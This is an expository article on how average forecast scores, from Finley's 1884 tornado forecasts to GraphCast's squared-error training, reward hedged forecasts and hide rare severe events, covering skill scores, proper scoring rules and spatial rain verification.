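# How average scores reward hedged forecasts and hide rare, severe failures, in AI weather models and AI safety tests

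## What an average score measures, shown by the tornado forecasts of 1884

Forecast verification is the practice of comparing forecasts with what later happened and scoring how well they matched. Weather services have done it since the nineteenth century. Machine-learning developers do much the same when they run a model on a set of test cases and report its average error or the share of answers it got right. An average makes two systems easy to compare, but most of the cases in it are ordinary, so a system can do badly on a few rare and serious ones, such as hurricanes, and its average will hardly change.

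Two uses of AI have made this problem more important. AI weather models are neural networks trained on past weather, usually to minimize some average error in their forecasts. AI safety tests measure how often a chatbot or software agent does something harmful, typically as a share of prompts or attempts. In both fields, the cases people worry about most are rare. Meteorologists have argued about how to score forecasts of rare events for more than 140 years, starting with tornado forecasts.

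### Finley's forecasts

In the spring of 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, issued experimental tornado forecasts for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Twice a day from March to May, he used the latest weather map to declare conditions in each district favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. A "favourable" forecast was correct if at least one funnel cloud crossed the district during the forecast period, usually eight hours, and an "unfavourable" one was correct if none did. Finley reported that more than 95% of the forecasts had come true.

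Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, a history of the episode, pools the results into a two-by-two table:

| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's forecasts produced 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct negatives. Accuracy is the share of forecasts that were right. Hits and correct negatives both count as right, so Finley's accuracy was (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6%.

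Two months after Finley published, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out a flaw in this number. A forecaster who said "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions, without looking at a weather map, would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. That forecaster would have lost Finley's 28 hits but avoided his 72 false alarms, for a net gain of 44 correct forecasts.

Finley's forecasts contained real information, even though they scored lower on accuracy than forecasting no tornado every time. A tornado followed 28% of his tornado forecasts and only 0.9% of the others. The odds of a tornado were about 45 times higher after a tornado forecast than after a forecast of no tornado. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a worked example from an Australian weather research centre, gives the same figure.

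### The remedies of the 1880s

Within six months, three people had proposed better scores. Those scores are all still used, mostly under the names of people who later reinvented them.

Gilbert left out the 2,680 easy cases. His "ratio of verification" divides the hits by the number of occasions when a tornado was forecast or seen, which gives 28 / (28 + 72 + 23) = 0.228. He then corrected for luck. If Finley had scattered his 100 tornado forecasts at random over the 2,803 occasions, about 1.8 would have hit. Subtracting 1.8 from the top and bottom of the fraction gives 0.216. The logician C. S. Peirce imagined a forecaster who is infallible some fraction of the time and guesses the rest of the time, and asked what fraction would reproduce Finley's table. The answer is the share of tornadoes Finley caught minus the share of tornado-free occasions when he raised a false alarm, or 28/51 − 72/2,752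 = 0.523. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle proposed a measure equal to the square of the correlation between forecast and outcome, and later a version of Finley's accuracy corrected for chance.

| Score | Modern name | Finley | "Never a tornado" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley's accuracy | proportion correct | 0.966 | 0.982 |
| Gilbert's first ratio | threat score, critical success index | 0.228 | 0 |
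| Gilbert's second ratio | equitable threat score | 0.216 | 0 |
| Peirce's score | Peirce skill score, true skill statistic | 0.523 | 0 |
| Doolittle, 1885 | squared correlation | 0.142 | undefined |
| Doolittle, 1888 | Heidke skill score | 0.355 | 0 |

The new scores give the lazy forecaster zero wherever they can be computed. They disagree widely about Finley, and much of the disagreement comes from how they treat false alarms. Peirce's formula divides the 72 false alarms by the 2,752 tornado-free occasions, so they barely lower Finley's score, while Gilbert's ratios count them directly against his 28 hits. Which treatment is right depends on how false alarms affect the people who hear them, which the table does not record.

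According to Murphy, Doolittle thought Finley was wrong to average the success rates of two unlike kinds of prediction. He saw no scientific value in his own chance-corrected accuracy either, because removing luck from a worthless number only made its worthlessness harder to see. In 1893 the German meteorologist Wladimir Köppen went further. He held that no single number could express what a set of forecasts is worth, and he preferred to print the table.

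### Why scores fade as events get rarer

Gilbert had noticed that his first ratio depends on how common the event is. Stephenson, Casati and colleagues worked out in *The extreme dependency score* (2008) what happens to all these scores as the event gets rarer. Three quantities are enough to follow the argument. The base rate *p* is the share of occasions on which the event happens. The hit rate *H* is the share of events that the forecaster warned of. The false-alarm rate *F* is the share of event-free occasions on which the forecaster gave a warning.

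For real weather forecasts, the hit rate *H* falls as the event's frequency *p* falls, since the wettest day in a thousand is harder to forecast than the wettest day in ten. Suppose *H* falls as some power of *p*, and the number of warnings stays in proportion to the number of events. Then the false alarm rate *F* shrinks roughly in proportion to *p*, and accuracy approaches 1 for every forecaster, even one who guesses. The threat score, the equitable threat score, the Heidke score and Peirce's score all approach 0 for every forecaster, which gives the impression that nobody can forecast rare events. The only exception would be a system whose hit rate held steady however rare the event became, and Stephenson and colleagues knew of no documented case in meteorology.

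A hypothetical forecaster shows the size of the effect. The forecaster issues exactly as many warnings as there are events and has a hit rate equal to the square root of the base rate.

| Base rate | Hit rate | Hit rate by guessing | Accuracy | Peirce's score | EDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.316 | 0.1 | 86.3% | 0.240 | 0.38 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.001 | 99.8% | 0.031 | 0.34 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 99.98% | 0.010 | 0.33 |

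In the bottom row, the forecaster catches a hundred times as many events as a guesser would. The forecaster's accuracy is nearly perfect, but the Peirce score is barely better than a guesser's.

The last column is the extremal dependence index, which Ferro and Stephenson, in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, proposed in 2011:

EDI = (log *F* − log *H*) / (log *F* + log *H*)

Because of the logarithms, the index compares how fast the two rates shrink and ignores how small they have become. It is 0 for guessing and at most 1. It replaced the extreme dependency score of 2008, which left *F* out of the formula, so a forecaster could earn a perfect 1 by predicting the event every time. The older score also changed with the base rate, even when *H* and *F* stayed the same. In one of Ferro and Stephenson's examples, *H* is 0.55 and *F* is 0.05, and the base rate rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The old score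 drops from 0.59 to 0.34, while the EDI stays at 0.67. ECMWF, the European weather centre, says that a symmetric variant, SEDI, has since been applied to rain forecasts from the UK Met Office and from the centre itself.

These indices distinguish good forecasters of rare events from poor ones, as intended, but they are little help in deciding whether to rely on either. The invented forecaster in the bottom row keeps a steady EDI of 0.33 and still misses 99 out of 100 events.

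### Forecasts, scores and losses

Finley's forecasts were yes or no, but most modern forecasts take other forms. A *point forecast* gives a single value, such as 12 mm of rain, without probabilities. A *probability forecast* gives the chance of an event, or a distribution over possible amounts. An *ensemble* is a set of forecasts, called *members*, for the same time that together express uncertainty. If 15 of 50 members predict rain, the forecaster can read that as a 30% chance.

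A *score* is any number that compares a forecast with the outcome. When lower is better, it is also called a *loss*, the machine learning term for the quantity that training tries to reduce. The most common loss for point forecasts is the squared error, the square of the difference between forecast and outcome. Its average over many cases is the *mean squared error* (MSE), and the square root of the MSE is the *root mean squared error* (RMSE). In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) found that 58 of the 63 forecasting papers in the 2008 volume of *Monthly Weather Review*, a leading meteorology journal, used squared error.

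*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. A forecaster who gave a 1.8% chance of a tornado on each of Finley's occasions would have been perfectly calibrated but useless. Good forecasts also have to be *sharp*, which means giving narrow ranges or probabilities well away from the average. The *tail* of a distribution, whether of weather values or of harms, is its rare, extreme end.

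### The mean and the median

Any loss function has an answer that does best on average, and this answer is often not the one that the forecaster thinks most likely. For squared error it is the mean. If *x* is the forecast and *Y* the unknown outcome, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

E(*x* − *Y*)² = variance of *Y* + (*x* − mean of *Y*)²

The forecaster has no influence on the variance. The second part vanishes when *x* equals the mean.

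Absolute error is the distance between forecast and outcome, and the median is the forecast with the lowest expected absolute error. Raising a forecast slightly increases the error if the outcome lies below it and reduces the error by the same amount if the outcome lies above it. Raising the forecast therefore lowers the expected error as long as more than half of the probability lies above it, and stops doing so at the median, where half lies on either side.

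Suppose there is a 90% chance of no rain tomorrow and a 10% chance of a cloudburst of 50 mm, with nothing in between.

| Point forecast | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mm (the median) | 250 | 5 |
| 5 mm (the mean) | 225 | 9 |
| 50 mm | 2,250 | 45 |

Squared error favours a forecast of 5 mm, even though the forecaster is certain that 5 mm will not fall. Absolute error favours 0 mm, which gives no warning of the cloudburst. Neither favours 50 mm. A neural network trained to reduce squared error tends towards forecasts like the 5 mm one, which is why AI weather models blur storms.

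Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset price illustrates the same point. A "statistician" knows the process that generates the price and forecasts its true mean each day. A "pessimist" forecasts 0.05 every day, and an "optimist" forecasts 5. Over 100,000 days, the statistician has the lowest average squared error, at 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist, who knows nothing about the process, has a slightly lower average absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 against 0.97. This happens because the median, not the mean, minimizes expected absolute error. If the statistician forecasts the true median each day instead, the average absolute error falls to 0.86. On another common measure, which takes the error relative to the forecast, the optimist beats both of the others.

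Gneiting advises either telling forecasters the scoring function in advance or asking them for a named quantity, such as the mean, and using a score that fits it. The second option does not work for every quantity. When the tail matters, a natural quantity to ask for is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fixed fraction of cases. But no scoring function always makes the true CVaR the unique best answer.

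### Proper scoring rules

With probability forecasts it is possible to remove one temptation altogether. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote at the US Weather Bureau about forecasters who studied the scoring system when they should have been studying the weather, and who would put down something other than what they believed because it scored better. He called this "hedging" or "playing the system". (The word also has a looser sense, a compromise between possible outcomes, and the 5 mm forecast is a hedge in that sense.)

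A linear score can reward forecasters for stating a probability they don't believe. It is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Jolliffe and Stephenson use it as their example of a bad score in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*. A forecaster who believes there is a 30% chance of rain and says so can expect a penalty of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Saying 0% lowers the expected penalty to 0.30. Under this score, forecasters always minimize their expected penalty by rounding their belief to 0 or 1.

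To fix this, Brier squared the distance. In the usual yes-or-no form, the Brier score is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* the outcome, and lower scores are better. If the true probability is 0.3, reporting it gives an expected score of 0.21, while rounding down to zero gives 0.30. A *proper scoring rule* is a score for probability forecasts whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probabilities or, since nobody knows those, the probabilities the forecaster believes. It is *strictly* proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster assigned to what happened. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) note in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that proper scores assess calibration and sharpness together. For quantities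 such as temperature, the standard choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up Brier scores over all possible thresholds.

Finley's forecasts do better under the Brier score only when they are expressed as probabilities between 0% and 100%. If "tornado" means 100% and "no tornado" means 0%, his average penalty is 95/2,803 = 0.034, while a forecaster who always says "no tornado" gets 0.018, which is the same problem Gilbert complained about. Replacing Finley's two words with the frequencies behind them, 28% and 0.9%, lowers his penalty to 0.0153, against 0.0179 for a constant forecast of 1.8%. That is an improvement of 14.2%, the same figure Doolittle reported in 1885. Finley's information was sound, but the yes-or-no format left part of it out. The calculation does rely on some hindsight, since nobody knew these frequencies in March 1884.

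Both scores are widely used. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) report in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that the forecasting site Good Judgement Open uses the Brier score and its rival, Metaculus, uses the logarithmic score. Prophet Arena, a benchmark for language models as forecasters, also uses the Brier score (*LLM-as-a-Prophet*, 2025).

For rare events the choice between them matters a great deal. Let the true chance of some disaster be 1 in 1,000. The expected Brier score of a stated probability *p* is

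0.001 × 0.999 + (*p* − 0.001)²

The first term does not depend on the forecast. Reporting the true probability, 0.001, makes the second term zero, and reporting 0 makes it 0.001², so declaring the disaster impossible worsens the average score by only one millionth. Under the logarithmic score the average penalty is infinite, because the disaster happens once in a thousand cases and the forecaster gave it zero probability.

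Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, compares two forecasts of the same 1-in-1,000 event, one of 0 and one of 1 in 400. The Brier score ranks the forecast of 0 higher. Jewson finds this absurd, because he considers 1 in 400 a decent estimate of a small probability and 0 a serious mistake, and he wants meteorologists to stop using the score. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) reaches a milder conclusion. Because the logarithmic score depends on relative differences between probabilities and the Brier score on absolute ones, the logarithmic score may suit alarm systems, where overconfidence can lead to deaths, and the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous.

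Even the logarithmic score, despite its infinite penalty for ruling out an event that then happens, can penalize other errors about rare events only lightly. If a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance and a forecaster says 1 in 10,000, the error adds about 0.0014 to the expected penalty per case. Saying 60% about a fair coin adds about 0.020, some fifteen times as much. Under the Brier score, the coin error adds more than 12,000 times as much as the disaster error. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that Brier scores give too much weight to questions about common events. A proper score gives forecasters their best expected result when they report their true beliefs, but it can still penalize large errors about rare events very little.

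An average score does not ensure honest forecasts if the forecaster cares about something other than the expected score. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster in 2023 who answers a benchmark's questions about US politics in 2025, when the presidential election is at even odds. A forecaster who bets everything on one candidate, and answers every other question as if that candidate had won, is much more likely to top the ranking than a calibrated forecaster, but is equally likely to fail completely.

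### Four ways an average misleads about rare cases

The best-scoring answer may itself be a hedge. In the cloudburst example, a forecast of 5 mm has the lowest expected squared error, but it is useless to someone deciding whether to clear the drains, because neither of the two possible days would bring 5 mm of rain.

An average score may also hide failures in the total or count them without regard to severity. Missing all 51 tornadoes lowers a forecaster's accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, and a funnel cloud over an empty field counts as much as one over a town. Finley's contemporaries recognised this problem. Murphy quotes H. H. Clayton, who in 1891 wanted to weight each kind of weather by its importance, even if the weights were somewhat arbitrary. A year earlier another critic, Nichols, had argued that the greater the danger, the smaller the probability that justifies a warning. CAWCR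 gives fog at airports as a modern example. Forecasting fog too often can be the right policy because missing it has such serious consequences, but scores based on squared error penalise that policy heavily.

Some failures are so rare that a test may not include any. If a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in each case, a test of 1,000 independent cases has about a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of containing none. In such a test, a forecaster who always called the disaster impossible gets a perfect result under both the Brier and the logarithmic score, and beats one who correctly gave it a 1 in 1,000 chance. The logarithmic score's infinite penalty for calling an event impossible applies only if the event occurs.

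A test may also leave out the situation that produces the failure, in which case more cases of the same kind would not help. Finley's trial covered three spring months in 18 districts, so ten more springs of data would not have shown how good his forecasts were in autumn or on the Pacific coast. A later critic, G. E. Curtis, applied Gilbert's chance-corrected ratio to Finley's forecasts for June 1885, a month outside the original trial. The ratio was 0.14, compared with 0.216 in the trial, and the difference may be due to the season or to luck. Finley conceded that his reporting stations, about 800 in all, were too few to cover the districts, so some of the 2,680 forecasts counted as correct negatives may have missed tornadoes that nobody reported.

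## Detailed rain forecasts that scored worse than coarse ones

Finley could count a tornado anywhere in a district as a hit. Modern weather models divide the map much more finely. A *physics-based model* solves the equations of the atmosphere on a grid. The distance between grid points, called the *grid spacing*, limits how small a feature the model can represent. A thunderstorm is too small to appear at a spacing of 100 km, but at 4 km the model produces storms that resemble those on radar. By about 2000, some centres could run such fine grids every day for a single region, and they wanted to know whether this had improved their rain forecasts.

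Mass, Ovens and colleagues (2001), in *Does Increasing Horizontal Resolution Produce Better Forecasts?*, compared two years of forecasts for western Washington State at grid spacings of 36, 12 and 4 km. They interpolated each forecast to the weather stations and compared it with the observations there. Rain scores improved from 36 to 12 km but generally got worse from 12 to 4 km. Part of the decline reflected a real error, because the 4 km model produced too much rain on windward slopes and mountain crests. But it was more accurate than the 12 km model for heavy rain on the windward slopes. Roberts and Lean (2008), in *Scale-Selective Verification of Rainfall Accumulations from High-Resolution Forecasts of Convective Events*, quote the group's 2002 conclusion that spacings below 10–15 km generally make forecasts more realistic but don't necessarily make them score significantly better.

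Ebert (2007), in *Assessing high resolution forecasts using fuzzy verification methods*, a talk at ECMWF, showed two forecasts of one day's rain around Sydney and asked the audience which one they would rather use. The 5 km model scored worse, with an RMSE of 13.0 against 4.6 for the 100 km model. Ebert (2009), in *A framework for neighbourhood verification of high resolution spatial forecasts*, chose a 5 km forecast of thunderstorms near Brisbane because it looked good to the eye. It put the rain slightly too far east, and its equitable threat score, for which 1 is perfect, was 0.27 for rain above 0.2 mm an hour and 0.15 for rain above 10 mm an hour. According to Ebert, a forecaster in Brisbane would still have found the map very useful, because forecasters don't take such maps literally. They may know from experience that a model usually places rain systems to within 40–70 km.

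### The double penalty

Suppose a storm will drop 10 mm of rain in either cell A or cell B, with equal probability, and leave the other cell dry. A forecaster who predicts 10 mm in one cell and none in the other is exactly right half the time. The other half, the squared error is 100 in each cell, or 200 in total, so the expected error is 100. A forecast of no rain misses the storm but raises no false alarm, so its error is always 100. A forecast of 5 mm in both cells is off by 5 mm in each, so its error is always 50. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a storm that could hit any one of ten cells.

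| Forecast | Expected squared error, 2 possible cells | Expected squared error, 10 possible cells |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm in one cell | 100 | 180 |
| No rain anywhere | 100 | 100 |
| 10 mm spread evenly over all cells | 50 | 90 |

The even spread scores best both times, although 5 mm never falls in either of the two cells. With ten cells, a realistic storm scores by far the worst, and a blank map scores nearly as well as the best forecast. Meteorologists call this the *double penalty* because one misplaced storm counts as two errors, a miss where it occurred and a false alarm where the forecast put it. Weygandt and colleagues (2004) said that detailed forecasts often had worse threat scores than smoother ones because of such near misses.

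Switching to absolute error does not help. In the two-cell case, all three forecasts have an expected error of 10 mm. With ten cells, the blank map scores best, with an expected error of 10 mm compared with 18 mm for each of the others. Lledó and colleagues point out in *Scale-dependent verification* that a person would usually prefer the misplaced storm to the blank map, especially if the displacement is small.

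A coarse model benefits from the double penalty even if no one intends it to. *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) explains that such a model cannot form the storm, so it incurs only one of the two penalties. The size of the advantage depends on how well the forecast map correlates with the observed one. *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error* (Antonio, 2026) shows that for a given correlation *r*, squared error is lowest when the forecast varies *r* times as much across the map as the real rain does. The correlation in Ebert's Brisbane case was 0.45, so the best-scoring map would have less than half the variation of the real rain.

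One solution is to measure displacement separately. *Distortion Representation of Forecast Errors* (Hoffman et al., 1995) divides forecast error into three parts. Displacement error is the part removed by moving the forecast to best fit the observed pattern, amplitude error is the part removed by rescaling the forecast, and residual error is what remains. When Du and colleagues (2000) applied the method to an ensemble rain forecast, displacement and amplitude accounted for most of the total error.

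### The fractions skill score

The most widely used spatial score is probably Roberts and Lean's *fractions skill score* (FSS). It compares how much of each neighbourhood is wet in the forecast and in the observations, but the wet cells don't have to match. For example, in a row of seven cells, a 10 mm storm might fall in cell 3 when the forecast put it in cell 5.

The method first marks every cell with more rain than a chosen threshold, say 4 mm, with a 1 and every other cell with a 0. It then centres a window on each cell and calculates the fraction of cells in the window that hold a 1, counting any cells beyond the edge of the grid as 0.

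| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed, 1-cell window | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forecast, 1-cell window | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Observed, 3-cell window | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forecast, 3-cell window | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Observed, 5-cell window | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 0 | 0 |
| Forecast, 5-cell window | 0 | 0 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

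The last step compares the observed fractions *O* with the forecast fractions *M*, summing over all cells:

FSS = 1 − Σ(*O* − *M*)² / (Σ*O*² + Σ*M*²)

A perfect forecast scores 1. With a one-cell window, the double penalty applies in full and the score is 1 − 2/2 = 0. The score rises to 1 − (4/9)/(6/9) = 0.33 with a three-cell window and 1 − (4/25)/(10/25) = 0.60 with a five-cell window.

Blurring the same misplaced storm into 2 mm in each of cells 3 to 7 reduces the squared error from 200 to 80, so the blurred forecast has a lower RMSE than the sharp one. But the blurred forecast's FSS is 0 at every window size, because none of its cells reaches 4 mm.

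Roberts and Lean call a forecast useful once its FSS reaches 0.5 plus half the share of the map that is wet. On a large map, a forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place reaches that level when the window is about twice as wide as the displacement. This tells forecasters the scale at which they can trust a model's rain, such as over areas at least 65 km wide.

Roberts and Lean tested the score on the UK Met Office's model at grid spacings of 12, 4 and 1 km, using 40 forecasts from ten days of summer showers and thunderstorms. They compared the forecasts with radar. At a threshold of 16 mm in four hours, the 12 km model never became useful at any window size because it so rarely produced rain that heavy. To judge location alone, they replaced the fixed threshold with a percentile, comparing the wettest 5% of each forecast map with the wettest 5% of the radar map. The 1 km model then became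 useful at a window size of 65 km and the 12 km model at 84 km, while the 4 km model was hardly better than the 12 km one.

The finest grid modestly improved the forecasts, but only over areas larger than about 10–15 km. Detailed forecasts can also score badly on the FSS. On 27 April 2004 all three models put thunderstorms in the wrong place, and for windows up to about 85 km the 1 km forecast scored worse than a random one. *Next-Day Convection-Allowing WRF Model Guidance*, an American comparison of forecasts from 2007, found no statistically significant gain from reducing the grid spacing from 4 km to 2 km, even on the FSS.

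With a 4 mm threshold, 5 mm and 50 mm of rain count the same in the score. Within a window, a solid line of storms also counts the same as scattered showers that cover as many cells. A model that is useful at scales of 65 km may also be no help in predicting which of two neighbouring valleys will flood.

It is also possible to hedge the FSS. Antonio rewrote it in terms of the averages, the variability and the correlation of the two sets of fractions. If both sets have a standard deviation equal to the observed mean, his formula reduces to

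FSS = 2(*b* + *r*) / (3 + *b*²)

where *b* is the forecast rain area divided by the observed one and *r* is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.2, a forecast with the right rain area (*b* = 1) scores 0.60. Forecasting 54% too much raises the score to 0.65. The temptation is greatest when the forecast is poor, and it vanishes when the correlation and the variability are both perfect. Percentile thresholds remove it, because they force both maps to have the same wet area, and Antonio recommends using the FSS only in that way or with some other correction for the bias.

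Even with percentiles, the FSS usually still rewards forecasts for making the fractions more uniform than the real ones. Antonio finds that this reward is small for forecasts with a reasonable correlation, and considerably smaller than the reward under a newer neighbourhood score built directly on squared error.

### Scores that compare whole storms

Object-based scores compare the properties of outlined areas of rain on the forecast and observed maps. SAL, which Heini Wernli and colleagues introduced in 2008, has three components, structure, amplitude and location, which are all zero for a perfect forecast. Amplitude compares the total rain on the two maps. Location measures the distance between their centres of mass, relative to the size of the map, and adds a second term that compares how widely the storms scatter around each centre. Structure compares the storms' total rain divided by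 their peak rain, a ratio that is large for wide, flat rain and small for a narrow burst.

In the seven-cell row, the sharp but misplaced storm scores 0 for structure, 0 for amplitude and 0.33 for location. The blurred version has the same amplitude and location scores, but its structure score is 1.33 on a scale from −2 to 2. SAL therefore separates the location error, which both forecasts share, from the excessive flatness of the blurred one.

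SAL's location term cannot detect some errors, such as a rotation of the whole pattern about its centre. A forecaster can also reduce the average location error by hedging. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit any of three towns, each 100 km from the other two. A forecast for one of the towns is wrong by 67 km on average, while a forecast for the point midway between them is always wrong by 58 km. The hedged forecast puts the storm where none will occur, but still gives it a realistic shape and the right amount of rain.

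MODE, which grew out of work by Davis and colleagues in 2006, smooths the rain field, outlines the areas above a threshold as "objects", and pairs forecast objects with observed ones by distance, size, shape and orientation. Developers can use it to see whether a model's storms are too large or too far north. The results depend on the chosen smoothing and threshold, and Roberts and Lean note that a forecast must already be fairly good before anyone can match its storms to observed ones. Johnson and colleagues (2013) used objects to compare models with 1 km and 4 km grids. The average area and shape of the storms were more realistic at 1 km, but their location was not significantly better.

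### Spatial scores for AI weather models

Most comparisons of global AI weather models have scored them point by point, as Loveday and Hertneky observe, but this is changing. *Observation-guided Interpolation Using Graph Neural Networks for High-Resolution Nowcasting in Switzerland* (2025) uses the FSS with 10 km windows to test how well an AI system predicts intense rain, and ECMWF has been testing the score for global models with kilometre-scale grids. Others still score each cell separately but score probabilities. *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model trained on satellite observations* (2026), for example, uses the CRPS and the Brier score. For individual storms, it leaves out cells where no heavy rain fell and no model predicted any chance of heavy rain, much as Gilbert left out the easy cases in 1884.

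*A Comparison of AI Weather Prediction and Numerical Weather Prediction Models* (Radford et al., 2025) tested rain forecasts for the United States from GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model, against those from two physics-based global models, the American GFS and ECMWF's IFS. GraphCast had the lowest RMSE. But the physics-based models' FSS rose more than GraphCast's as the windows grew, which suggests that they had the intensity about right and the location wrong. An object-based comparison found that GraphCast's areas of light rain were too large and its areas of heavy rain much too small.

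Loveday and Hertneky compared GraphCast, which has a grid spacing of roughly 25 km, with HRRR, the 3 km physics-based model that the US weather agency NOAA runs for the United States. They checked 973 daily forecasts from 2022 to 2024 against rain gauges. To avoid the double penalty, they treated all the grid values around a gauge as members of an ensemble and scored that ensemble with the CRPS. In the two-cell example, a sharp forecast for cell A then becomes a 50% chance of 10 mm in each cell, which is exactly right. Its CRPS is 2.5 per cell, against 5 for the forecast of 5 mm in both, so the sharp forecast now scores better.

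For extreme rain, above the local 99th percentile, the comparison used a version of the CRPS that counts only amounts over that threshold. When the models were compared grid point by grid point, GraphCast scored better than HRRR at every lead time up to 48 hours, even though it predicted heavy rain far less often than heavy rain fell. When the scores used neighbourhoods of about the same physical size for both models, HRRR was better at short lead times but not at longer ones. This second comparison is somewhat uneven, because the smallest matched area holds 63 HRRR values and only one GraphCast value, so only HRRR's forecast could include any uncertainty there. The results were similar for a larger area with 567 HRRR values and nine GraphCast values.

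The choice of threshold can also reverse a ranking. In *Bridging short- and medium-range weather forecasting with machine learning*, Smith, Pope and colleagues (2026) tested NOAA's experimental AI model Nested-EAGLE, which has a 6 km grid over the United States, on 1,426 forecasts. When the thresholds were fixed amounts of rain, HRRR had the best FSS at all but the lowest amounts. When they were percentiles, Nested-EAGLE had the best FSS beyond six hours ahead, and HRRR scored below even the much coarser GFS. Nested-EAGLE was better at placing the storms but worse at making them heavy enough, which Smith and colleagues attribute to its training on squared error.

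## GraphCast: how training on squared error smooths storms away

In the American rain comparison, GraphCast had the lowest RMSE, but its areas of heavy rain were much too small. One would expect both results from the way Google DeepMind trained it. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network with 36.7 million adjustable numbers. The network takes the state of the global atmosphere now and six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours from now. Each state has 227 values, such as temperature, wind and humidity at various heights, for each of about a million points up to 28 km apart. To look further ahead, the program feeds each prediction back in as input. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast, which takes less than a minute on a single chip.

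The developers trained the network on data for 1979 to 2017 from ERA5, ECMWF's *reanalysis*, which reconstructs past weather from observations and a physics-based model. Training adjusted the network to reduce its loss, the average squared error against ERA5. Weights in the average put the variables on a common scale, count each grid cell by its area and favour the dense air near the ground. The loss has no term for how realistic the forecast map is.

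For the first 300,000 rounds of training, the network predicted only one six-hour step. Over another 11,000 rounds, the developers lengthened the forecasts from two steps to twelve (three days) and counted the error at every step. This *roll-out* training improved the forecasts for later days but also made them blurrier. According to Lam and colleagues, it encourages GraphCast to represent uncertainty by smoothing its output.

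### Why a weakened forecast scores better

Take one quantity, such as the wind at some location, and measure it as a departure from its average, in units of its standard deviation. The outcomes then have a variance of 1. Let the forecast have a standard deviation of *s*, its *amplitude*, and a correlation of *r* with the outcome. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, show that the expected squared error is

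*s*² + 1 − 2*sr*

which is the same as (*s* − *r*)² + (1 − *r*²). Multiplying all the forecast departures by a constant changes *s* but leaves *r* alone, so a forecaster can choose any amplitude without knowing anything more about the weather. The error is lowest when *s* = *r*. This is the rule that Antonio found for rain maps. Realistic amplitude is optimal only for a perfect forecast.

The table gives the results for a correlation of 0.5. The last column assumes that the values follow a normal distribution.

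| Forecast | Amplitude *s* | Expected squared error | Share of forecasts more than 2 standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic amplitude | 1 | 1.00 | 2.3% |
| Half amplitude | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.003% |
| Always the average | 0 | 1.00 | 0% |

The forecast with realistic amplitude scores no better than one that predicts the average every day. Halving the amplitude cuts the squared error by a quarter but almost eliminates forecasts of extremes. With one forecast a day, the real weather is more than two standard deviations above the mean about eight times a year, while the half-amplitude forecast predicts this about once in 86 years.

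At this correlation, only about 18% of the realistic forecast's predictions above two standard deviations would come true, so it is not an especially good source of warnings either. That is still nearly eight times the rate from guessing, and a user who prepares for storms at that probability would want those warnings. The half-amplitude forecast contains the same information, because doubling it gives the realistic one, but a user has to know to double it.

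### Why fine detail and later days blur most

A weather map has features of many sizes, and the best amplitude differs between them. Subich and colleagues, who work at Canada's weather service, treat the map as a sum of wave patterns, from waves that span the globe to ripples a few tens of kilometres long. The *wavenumber* is roughly the number of waves that fit around the Earth, so a wavenumber of 100 corresponds to a wavelength of about 400 km. The squared error of the whole map is exactly the sum of the squared errors at each wavenumber, and each of those has a familiar form:

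*P*f + *P*o − 2*C*√(*P*f *P*o)

Here *P*f and *P*o are the *power* of the forecast and of the observed weather at that wavenumber, the sum of the squared wave amplitudes. The *coherence* *C* takes the place of the correlation. The error is lowest when the forecast waves have *C* times the amplitude of the real ones, and so *C*² times the power. A network that minimizes squared error should keep 81% of the power at a scale where the coherence is 0.9, 25% where it is 0.5 and 4% where it is 0.2.

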